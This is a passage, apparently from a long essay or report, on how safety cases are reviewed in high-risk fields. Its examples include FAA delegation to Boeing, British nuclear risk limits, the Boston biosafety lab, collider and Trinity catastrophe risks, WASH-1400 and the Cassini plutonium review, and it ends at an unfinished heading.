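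The FAA therefore had a poor understanding of the software. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees who acted for the FAA were independent enough, HSToday reported.

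Being paid by the government doesn't guarantee a reviewer's independence either. FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House findings reported in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The known examples concerned rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection for fuel tanks on the 787, so they don't explain the failure over MCAS.

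Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had complied with the regulations, and the inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. The House staff concluded that the process itself was at fault. Delegation was probably only part of the problem. An FAA engineer given the same incomplete information might also have approved MCAS, although the people best placed to supply what was missing worked for Boeing.

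### Delegation after the crashes

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new employee a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

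The act did not change who pays the reviewers. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification staff and made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA kept more of the work for itself on the next model, the MAX-7. When it approved the design on 3 August 2026, after almost a decade, the agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses (FAA, 2026).

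The FAA has, however, returned another task to Boeing. Each finished aeroplane needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of poor production quality. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority under the ODA scheme for three years. That September it announced that Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). On 17 July 2026 it allowed Boeing to issue all of them from the following Monday, because both had reported comparable findings over eight months (FAA, 2026).

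This comparison is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but weaker than the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Boeing's inspectors and the government's looked at different aeroplanes, and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results. Similar findings could also mean both sides miss the same faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had failed to refit four bolts. The aeroplane was only a few months old. The FAA itself had issued the aeroplane's certificate, but by then the cabin lining hid the place where the bolts should have been.

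The FAA says its inspectors will now have more time to look for problems earlier in production, when they may be able to see such a mistake. They will also have more aeroplanes to watch, because the agency has raised the limit it imposed on MAX production after the accident from 38 a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

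## Setting the scope, the burden of proof and the acceptable risk beforehand

However an industry chooses and pays its reviewers, someone has to decide which hazards the review will cover, who must prove what, and how much risk is acceptable. These decisions can determine the verdict before anyone checks a calculation.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose nobody has tested whether the relief valve on the ammonia tank works in a fire. If the reviewer has to show that the tank is dangerous, he has no evidence, and the tank goes into service. If the factory has to show that the tank is safe, the tank stays empty until somebody tests the valve.

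Reviewers in the British nuclear industry assume that a proposed activity is unsafe until the operator convinces them otherwise. ONR expects the operator itself to identify where a plant falls short of good engineering practice, and to show that the cost of fixing this would be grossly disproportionate. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, adds that operators should make up for uncertainty with cautious assumptions, so doubt counts against the plant, unlike in a "good news culture".

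This can feel unnatural to scientists. Kent, who corrected the probabilities in the collider reviews, observed in 2000 that researchers often dismiss a hypothesis that has at most a 1% chance of being correct, because it isn't worth pursuing. That is sensible in everyday research, where a mistake does little harm. But when scientists are trying to rule out a global catastrophe, a 1% chance of error is alarmingly high, and Kent thought even one in a million was.

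Making an activity wait until its operator has shown it is safe can do harm. While a laboratory that might develop a vaccine stands empty, people may die of the disease. No one can prove that an activity carries no risk, so a reviewer who demands such proof will reject everything. An operator can meet the burden of proof only if it knows how much it has to prove.

### Writing down the hazards first

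Omissions are the hardest faults to see in a safety case, because a reviewer tends to think about what is in the document. To guard against them, British nuclear reviewers list the hazards they expect before they open the safety case, then compare their list with the hazards it covers. If the reviewer of the ammonia tank has listed a delivery lorry and the safety case doesn't mention one, he can ask why.

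The method works only for hazards the reviewer can think of, so it helps if several people write their lists separately. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards are still missing. Suppose one reviewer lists 20 hazards and another lists 15, with 12 in common. The second reviewer thought of 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If she thinks of 60% of all hazards, her 15 come from a total of about 25, of which the two lists contain 23. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to think of, as the lengthwise force on the Fermilab magnet seems to have been.

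### What the Boston assessment left out

In 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, awarded Boston University a grant to build a laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases. Part of it would work at biosafety level 4, the strictest level, used for agents such as the Ebola virus. NIH assessed what would happen if containment in that part failed completely, and concluded that the risk to the community was negligible. Local residents disagreed and sued in state and federal courts. A Massachusetts court threw out the state's approval of a parallel review by the university as "arbitrary and capricious", and the state's highest court upheld the decision, according to NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012).

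NIH drafted a further assessment, and Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, part of the American national academies, to review it. The Council's committee found the draft inadequate. Its report, *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007), commends NIH for consulting the community about which pathogens to study, but finds that the consultation had apparently produced a selection that did not represent a worst case. The committee wanted NIH to include diseases that spread readily and to show that its outbreak model was sensitive to population density.

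This omission was serious because the residents wanted to know whether the laboratory should be somewhere less crowded. If a disease hardly ever passes from person to person, it matters little whether an infected technician goes home to a city or a village. An assessment limited to such diseases would find the sites about equally safe, even if the city was much more dangerous for a laboratory that also handled influenza. Its approval of the Boston site would have been worth very little by the test for a rubber stamp, however carefully NIH had done the calculations.

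The National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010) summarises the committee's other concerns, including the choice of scenarios, the modelling and the treatment of poor and minority neighbourhoods. NIH had also left deliberate release out of its assessment, although Massachusetts had asked for it to be included. The committee asked why in its first written question, which is reproduced in NIH's *National Institutes of Health's Technical Clarification Responses to Questions*.

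NIH started again in March 2008 with a panel of 16 outside experts in fields from epidemiology to bioethics. It also asked the Council to reconvene its committee, which advised on the scope of the new studies (National Research Council (2008)), so the critics had a say in the questions before anyone had calculated the answers. The committee then reviewed the work at several stages and called the penultimate draft "a substantial improvement" (National Research Council). NIH's *Availability of the Draft Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012) opened a draft to public comment that February and announced a hearing.

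The final version was 2,717 pages long and covered 13 pathogens, including the Ebola and SARS viruses and the 1918 pandemic influenza strain. The analysts identified about 300 events that could lead to a release, sorted them into 30 categories, and chose a few to study in detail: a needlestick, a broken centrifuge tube, an earthquake, transport accidents and malicious acts. They explained some of the exclusions. For example, they left out hurricanes because a severe earthquake would do similar damage to the building and the consequences would probably be worse. They also compared the Boston site with a suburban one in Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and a rural one in Peterborough, New Hampshire.

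NIH again concluded that the risks were low and differed little between the sites. But the new scope had changed what people knew about the risk. Most of the danger to the public came from 1918 influenza and SARS, which spread between people and were the kind of pathogen the committee had wanted included. For influenza, NIH estimated that an outbreak of more than 100 infections would happen once every 100 to 10,000 years. Over the laboratory's expected life of 50 years, that is a chance of between 0.5% and about 40%. The top of the range is probably much too high, because the analysts chose pessimistic assumptions where data were lacking, but "negligible" was still a poor description of the risk.

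Some gaps remained. The public could read only a summary of the analysis of malicious acts, because the details might have helped an attacker. Five of the pathogens could have become established in local animals, insects or soil, and NIH openly acknowledged that it lacked the data to predict what would follow.

### Limits for individuals and for large accidents

NIH's summary of its Boston assessment calls the risks "very low" without naming a level that would have been too high, so it is hard to say what result could have counted against the laboratory. The first Brookhaven collider report, which called its margin comfortable, had a similar weakness. (Kent corrected his figure for that margin in 2015, from one in 5,000 to about one in 10,000.) If the authors had agreed on a limit before doing the calculation, they would have had to compare their result with it.

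British nuclear regulation has such limits. ONR divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and the draft principles give these annual figures:

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of any individual from radiation in an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
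| Accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

If a plant's risk falls between the two columns, the law still requires the operator to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. A risk of one in 20,000 may be illegal if a cheap valve would halve it. In the right-hand column, ONR's inspectors stop seeking improvements, provided the estimate is credible. An old plant above the upper limit can keep running for a time only if the operator shows that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. The figures have no legal force of their own, and ONR uses them to guide its inspectors' judgement.

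An operator could also meet an annual limit by averaging a brief high risk over the whole year. Suppose the factory takes the relief valve off its tank for one week, and that running that way for a full year would carry a one in 500 risk of killing a neighbour. The week adds only one in 26,000, which is below the limit of one in 10,000. ONR does not accept a justification that relies solely on such averages, and expects the operator to control the risk during that week.

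The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a different approach in its 1986 safety goals, which compared the risks from reactors with the other risks Americans face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. The commission's staff translated these limits into annual risks of about one in 2 million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer. Because engineers can estimate damage to a reactor more easily than deaths outside it, they also use two simpler targets. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000 years. If a country had 100 reactors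 that only just met the first target, one core would be seriously damaged per century on average.

The American figures are goals, so it is fairer to compare them with the British "broadly acceptable" level, which is close to them. The British limit of one in 10,000 is much higher because it is the most risk that ONR will normally tolerate.

### Kent's 120 deaths

None of these limits was designed for a risk to everyone on Earth. The CERN theorists put the chance that RHIC would destroy the planet at no more than 2 in 100 million over its planned ten-year run. That sounds reassuring, because an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year is about the same and doesn't stop most people from swimming.

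Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the figure by the number of people who would die. With a world population of 6 billion, a probability of 2 in 100 million gives

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

expected deaths. This doesn't mean that 120 people would die, since the only possible outcomes in the example are no deaths and 6 billion. Kent's claim is that the gamble is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He relies on two principles of standard risk analysis. The first is that people are normally averse to risk, so they consider a gamble no better than its average outcome. The other is that the loss of a large number of lives is at least as bad, per life, as the loss of one. He then asks whether the government would have authorised RHIC if a radiation hazard were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He thinks it clearly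 would not, and guesses that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer.

Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people, as ONR does for accidents with 100 deaths or more. It is hard to see why the limits should stop getting stricter above some larger number of deaths.

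Kent compared the collider with British policy on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The radiation protection authority wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If the highest acceptable chance of killing about five people is one in a million per year, then for the same number of expected deaths, the highest acceptable chance of killing everybody is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. The CERN limit for RHIC was 2 million times higher. ONR's current figures give a similar answer. Its broadly acceptable level for an accident with 100 deaths, one in 10 million, scales to roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 6 billion deaths, and its upper limit scales to 2 × 10⁻¹³.

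These figures exclude everyone not yet born. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives would lower the acceptable risk to about 10⁻²² per year. Kent calls this calculation crude and accepts that people disagree about whether the loss of future lives is a separate harm, but his conclusion about RHIC doesn't depend on the calculation.

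### A bound is not an estimate

The most important objection is that 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, and the evidence behind it was equally consistent with zero risk. So there is no reason to think that the expected number of deaths from RHIC was anywhere near 120.

Kent agrees, and says that the risk is zero if current physics is right. But he was criticising people who had offered the bound as sufficient reassurance on its own. He tests their claim by asking whether we would still go ahead if we knew that the true risk equalled the bound. If not, the safety case needs something more. At RHIC, that was the theoretical case against strangelets. Kent left open whether this theoretical case was sufficient on its own, and warned only that it is not independent of the bounds, which also rest on theoretical assumptions. His argument therefore shows that the bound was too weak to stand alone,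 but not that the collider was dangerous.

Another objection is that Kent counts the experiment's risk but ignores its benefits, which might include discoveries that save lives. He accepts this as a partial criticism of the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, but replies that people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for RHIC have already taken its benefits into account. Besides, a risk can be worth taking without being negligible, and the physicists had claimed that this one was negligible.

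The complaint that nobody could ever meet such a limit is harder to answer. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, a safety argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed could meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster, should the argument be flawed, were less than one in a trillion. Few arguments about new physics can meet that condition. Kent thought that more theoretical work and a cautious start to the experiments could have lowered the bounds considerably. That seems right, but a factor of 2 million is a lot to ask. A limit this low may be most useful as a reason to keep looking for evidence, just as British operators must keep reducing a tolerable risk.

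### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists had faced the same problem during the Second World War. Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, calculated that the heat of the explosion might start runaway nuclear fusion in the air. He raised this with colleagues, including Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. They satisfied themselves that it would not happen, and the first test took place in July 1945.

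The best-known version of the calculation is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from these collisions faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air. The three physicists compared the gain with the loss at different temperatures.

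Where they were uncertain, they assumed the worst case. For example, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every contact between two nuclei caused a reaction. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees, which only a bomb far larger than any then planned could produce. In a fireball that large, escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off more of their energy, increasing the margin. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

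This was a good use of the burden of proof, because the paper assumed the worst and still found no danger. It also acknowledged that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than it had considered, and called for further work. This caution about the model was justified, as the Castle Bravo mistake at the same laboratory showed eight years later. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, redid the analysis of the atmosphere and ruled out a runaway reaction there and in the oceans.

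### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later described a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Compton also said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

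There are good reasons to doubt the number. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. When he asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe thought the analysis had ruled out the danger. Yet Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered a risk of about three in a million just acceptable in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so by Kent's method this risk amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.

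Nobody outside the project could object to the threshold or the physics, because the work was secret. The people who judged the danger were also building the bomb, and they believed Germany might build one first. They may well have been right to go ahead. But billions of people, many of them in neutral countries, would have suffered from a mistake without knowing that anyone had made a decision.

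An outsider protested before the American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, one of which was to be under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and physicists who knew more had good answers to this concern. But he also argued, without relying on expertise, that the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

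### Who may set the limit for others?

Physicists know more than other people about how likely an experiment is to go wrong, but this gives them no special authority to decide how much risk others should accept. Kent objects to letting the limit on acceptable risk depend on the personal criteria of scientists chosen by the people in charge of the experiment. Those scientists may sincerely hold criteria that differ from what the public, or experts on risk, would choose. He wants a limit that is generally agreed on well before any particular experiment, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in the outcome.

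National regulators come reasonably close to this for ordinary dangers. ONR publishes its limits and consults on changes to them, and the government that gave it its powers is accountable to voters. In Boston, residents with no formal role in the review used the courts to widen its scope. But no regulator represents the whole world, and future generations can't take part in a consultation.

Even a body with the right to decide would have to choose between very different standards. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent understands the appeal but thinks the comparison is a mistake, because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.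 The asteroid test allows a million times more risk than his own limit of 10⁻¹⁵, and we could not find out which limit is right by learning more about strangelets.

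## Checking the analysis: reading, recalculating and doing it again

An agreed limit on risk is little use until someone checks whether the plant meets it. The reviewer of the ammonia tank could read the safety case and question its authors, or test the few calculations the answer depends on. He could also sit in while the engineers do the analysis, or do his own from scratch.

| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Cost |
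|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and questioning | Missing hazards, gaps in the argument, claims without evidence | Errors in calculations that nobody repeats | Days or weeks for one or two people |
| Testing the critical parts | Unsuitable methods and data, false precision | Faults in the parts left untested | Months for a small group |
| Watching the work | Bad choices that the team can still change | Assumptions the watchers come to share | A panel's part-time work, often for years |
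| A separate analysis | Errors in the original model, including omissions | Errors that both teams make | Up to as much as the original |

### Reading and questioning

The British nuclear industry's guide to peer review covers the process from agreeing the scope to writing comments and closing them out. The scope defines which plant and operations are reviewed and which decision the review is meant to inform. If a review of "the ammonia tank" doesn't include the hose that fills it, the reviewer should find that out before starting and ask who is reviewing the hose.

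After writing down the hazards he expects, he reads the safety case from the top. ONR expects it to be complete "for its intended purpose", so he first asks whether the main claims, if true, would make the tank safe enough. He then traces some of them to the underlying evidence, such as the plate on the relief valve.

A reviewer can't check the evidence for every claim in a safety case of several thousand pages. If 5% of the claims rest on bad evidence and he checks ten at random, he has a 40% chance of finding at least one that does. He would have to check 45 to raise this to 90%. It is better to start with the claims that matter most to the result and add a few at random, so that the authors can't predict which ones he will check.

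Hazard studies are harder to check. Typically, a team of engineers and operators goes through the drawings pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if each pipe had no flow, too much pressure, or flow in the wrong direction. This might take a dozen people several weeks, and the result depends on what they happened to think of. A reviewer can't repeat that at his desk, but he can find out who was in the room and whether any of them had operated or maintained such a plant. He can check that the drawings were up to date and look for signs of haste, such as a long run of entries that read "no hazard". He can also take two or three pipes and ask the same questions with someone from the night shift. If they quickly find a hazard the team missed, he has good reason to doubt the rest of the study.

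The reviewer puts his comments in writing and separates those the project must resolve before it goes ahead from suggestions. The authors reply in writing. The reviewer, not the project manager, should then decide whether each reply is good enough to close the comment. If the authors reply that the factory will test the valve every year, they have only made a promise. ONR asks its inspectors to seek assurance that a company has identified every such requirement and can track it through to the plant. The comment should therefore stay open at least until the test is in the maintenance schedule.

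### How engineers calculate a rare accident

A careful reader may still approve a wrong number if each step towards it looks reasonable. This is a particular danger with accidents that have never happened, because engineers can't measure their frequency and have to work it out from smaller, more common failures. An event tree traces everything that could follow from one event, while a fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes.

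Suppose a fire breaks out beside the ammonia tank once in 100 years. Sprinklers should keep the tank cool. If they fail, the pressure rises and the relief valve should open. If the valve sticks, the tank bursts.

| Sprinklers | Relief valve | Outcome | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (98%) | Not needed | The tank stays cool | About once a century |
| Fail (2%) | Opens (99%) | Ammonia escapes through the valve | About once in 5,000 years |
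| Fail (2%) | Sticks (1%) | The tank bursts | Once in 500,000 years |

The 2% comes from a fault tree. The sprinklers fail if their control valve sticks, which has a 1% chance, *or* if no water arrives. No water arrives only if the electric pump *and* its diesel backup both fail. Each pump has a 10% chance of failing, so if the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. Adding the two 1% chances gives 2%, minus a tiny correction for cases in which the valve sticks and both pumps fail.

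Now suppose that one fire in ten burns through a cable that both pumps need. Both pumps then fail in about 11% of fires and the sprinklers in about 12%, so the tank bursts about once in 85,000 years, six times as often as before. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure. A reviewer who repeated every calculation in the first version would have found nothing wrong.

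### The Reactor Safety Study

NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, was the first full application of these methods to nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the work in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Earlier attempts had gone badly, as Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. In the 1960s a contractor's estimates of the probability of a catastrophic accident went as low as 10⁻¹⁶ per year, which means a reactor would have one, on average, every 700,000 or so times the age of the universe.

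More than 50 people worked on the new study for about three years. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty of a factor of five. Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of NRC, quoted the press release for the final report, in which NRC told the public that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

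The regulators' own staff had been fairly content with the study. As director of regulation, Muntzing sent Rasmussen their comments in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. He thought some of the consequence calculations were optimistic and suggested improvements, but he was in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low.

Morris Udall, a congressman who held hearings on the study in 1977, was less satisfied. He thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and he asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study. It chose a mix of critics, defenders and people who had not been involved, and they took about a year.

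The committee published its conclusions in September 1978 as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

### Three control rods and four valves

One of the calculations they tested was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail to work. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. At the other extreme, the study's authors assumed that whenever one rod failed, there was a 1% chance that all three would, which gives one in a million. They then took the geometric mean of the two figures:

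√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower figure was absurdly low, and nobody had a reason to think the truth lay halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in 2 million, which is 500 times higher than the procedure's result.

The committee preferred a later estimate by NRC's staff, who had looked at what had actually happened. In 659 reactor-years of operation, engineers had once found a shutdown system out of order during a test. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The chance that the system would be out of order when the reactor needed it was therefore about

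1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵

or one in 17,000, four to five times the study's estimate for the system. A single failure is thin evidence, but it is easier to defend than a midpoint between two guesses.

The committee found a different kind of mistake in the study's analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. In March 1975 the fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. The last four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours. The study estimated the probability that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and losing them would have been more dangerous. It assumed a constant failure rate and got 63%.

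In fact the valves ran on compressed air, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues compared the study's reasoning to a prediction about a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank. On the same assumption, the car would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank. A statistician could have checked the 63% and found it correct, but only someone who knew how the valves worked could have seen that it was meaningless.

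Common causes also take away the warnings that engineers rely on. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, it will happen on average once in a million attempts. After 10,000 attempts, there would be only a 1% chance that the accident had happened, but engineers would have seen each kind of failure about 100 times. (Lewis and colleagues wrote that the first two failures would occur some 10,000 times, apparently because they confused failures with attempts, so reviewers' work needs checking too.) A fire that causes all three failures at once gives no such warning. The committee was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and human error added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. It recommended concentrating on the events that start common-cause failures, since most of these events are known.

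### What the committee could not settle

The study was nearly a foot thick, and Lewis and colleagues found it very difficult to follow any calculation from beginning to end. They had to take some of it on trust. For example, they did not verify that the many discarded accident sequences together added little risk. None of them was an expert on human error, so they relied on outside specialists for that part.

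They also disagreed about what the study might have missed. Some thought unknown sequences could add only modestly to the total. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than operating experience alone could prove.

After testing the critical parts of the study, the committee thought a factor of five was too small for the uncertainty, but it did not have time to work out the right one. On *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

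The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, thought this was too harsh. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the figures were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably pessimistic. EPRI's members wanted to run reactors, but EPRI had also reviewed the study in more detail than the committee had, and it agreed with the committee on most other issues.

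### The summary, the praise and the regulator's response

Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of the executive summary, the part most people read. They found its tone "generally soothing". It compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from car crashes and hurricanes, and so left out the cancers that might appear years later. It also put too little emphasis on the uncertainty.

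But the committee considered the method itself sound and wanted NRC to use it more, trusting it most for comparing accidents with one another. The study had shown, for example, that small leaks of cooling water and human error contributed a lot to the risk. The committee complained that NRC's research and inspection priorities did not reflect this.

The NRC accepted the findings on 18 January 1979. In the statement Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to send the committee's report to everyone known to have received the study, and to look for past decisions that relied on the study's numbers. It also supported wider use of the method, as the committee had recommended.

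The accident at Three Mile Island, a small leak made worse by human error, happened ten weeks later. The study and then the committee had drawn attention to this kind of accident. The NRC had corrected its public statements quickly, but it had not had time to change its priorities much. After the accident, it began new research on human error, fires and earthquakes. It later drafted a new analysis of five plants to update the study, and in June 1989 it formed a special committee to review the draft.

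Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's committee, looked back in 2015 and judged that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He wasn't a neutral judge of the NRC's work, since he had joined its research office a month before the committee reported. But his view is consistent with the committee's finding that the authors had been too sure of their figures.

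### Watching while the work is done

The NRC set up Lewis's committee 21 months after it published the final study. By then, the study team could not easily redo a faulty calculation, and the press had already reported the results. A reviewer who is there from the beginning can object to a bad assumption before the team builds anything on it.

Nobody has measured how hard the ground at a particular nuclear plant will shake once in 10,000 years, so an earthquake study's answer depends heavily on which experts the analysts ask and how they combine the opinions. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each studied the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern and central United States and got very different answers for some of the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Budnitz, examined why and concluded in 1997 that many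 of the main pitfalls were in the procedure rather than the seismology.

SSHAC proposed that a study should represent the whole range of views that informed scientists could defend. It set out four levels of effort. At Level 1, a small team works mainly from published research. At Level 2, the team also contacts the scientists who produced the data and models. Level 3 adds workshops where those scientists present competing models and the team questions them. At Level 4, several experts each make their own full assessment, and a facilitator combines the results. The higher levels cost much more, so they make sense only for dangerous plants or for results that many sites will share. One Level 3 study of where earthquakes could start in the central and eastern United States ran from 2008 to 2011.

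At Levels 3 and 4, a participatory peer review panel follows the work throughout. Its members comment on the plan, attend the workshops, send the team written comments and review the draft report. They finish with a letter stating whether the team followed the procedure and justified its technical choices. If the panel notices at the first workshop that everyone there favours the same model of a fault, the team can invite a critic of that model to the second, which would be too late if the panel reviewed only the finished report.

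The panel risks becoming a co-author of the analysis, just as a reviewer of the ammonia tank can end up designing it. If a member suggests a colleague's model of the fault and the team adopts it, the member will later have to judge his own suggestion. The risk is greater here because the procedure requires years of contact between the panel and the team.

SSHAC gives the team sole responsibility for the results. Panel members watch and comment but do not take part in the team's decisions. A careful member will ask the team to justify its choice of model without proposing a replacement. This is hard to do consistently because a pointed question often reveals the answer the questioner wants. A project with enough money could also give the final report to a reviewer who had attended none of the workshops. That reviewer would know less than the panel about the team's choices but would have no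 earlier involvement to defend.

### A separate analysis

NASA launched the Cassini spacecraft towards Saturn on 15 October 1997 with about 33 kilograms of plutonium dioxide on board. Sunlight at Saturn is too weak for the solar panels of the time, so the spacecraft generated its electricity from the plutonium's heat. The plutonium could have escaped in a launch accident, or in August 1999 if a navigation error had sent the spacecraft into the atmosphere as it flew past the Earth to gain speed.

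American policy required an Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel to evaluate the risk before the White House decided whether to allow the launch. The Department of Energy, which supplied the generators, prepared the project's safety analysis. The panel's leaders came from NASA, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency, so two of the agencies behind the mission also helped review it.

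The panel's specialists commented on the project's analysis and also built their own models of how an accident might unfold and how much plutonium might escape. In 2000 Michael Frank described the work on accidental re-entry in *Risk Analysis*. He emphasised the uncertainties, because the analysts had to go far beyond the conditions anyone had tested.

NASA's own estimates show why a second analysis was worth having. In 1995 it estimated that an accidental re-entry during the flyby might cause about 2,300 deaths from cancer over 50 years. By 1997 it had revised this to about 120, although the amount of plutonium was the same. But NASA put the chance of such an accident at less than one in a million, so even the higher figure implied only about 0.002 expected deaths. An error in the probability could matter much more than the dispute over the consequences, so a second team with limited time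 would do best to check the navigation first.

In August 2019 a presidential memorandum replaced the separate panels formed for each mission with a permanent Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. The board mainly judges the quality of a mission's own safety analysis and identifies any significant gaps. This is closer to testing the critical parts of the analysis than to redoing it. It should save time and money, especially when a new mission carries a familiar type of generator, and a permanent board can remember what went wrong on earlier missions. But the reviewers start from the project's model, so they may be less likely to notice what it leaves out. That matters more for a new kind of space reactor than for a generator tested for decades.

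Even a full second analysis is less independent if it uses the same methods as the first. After WASH-1400, a German team did a similar study of the Biblis nuclear plant and, according to Bartel, got similar results. The team used similar techniques, so some of that agreement could come from shared errors.

### The Nimrod safety case

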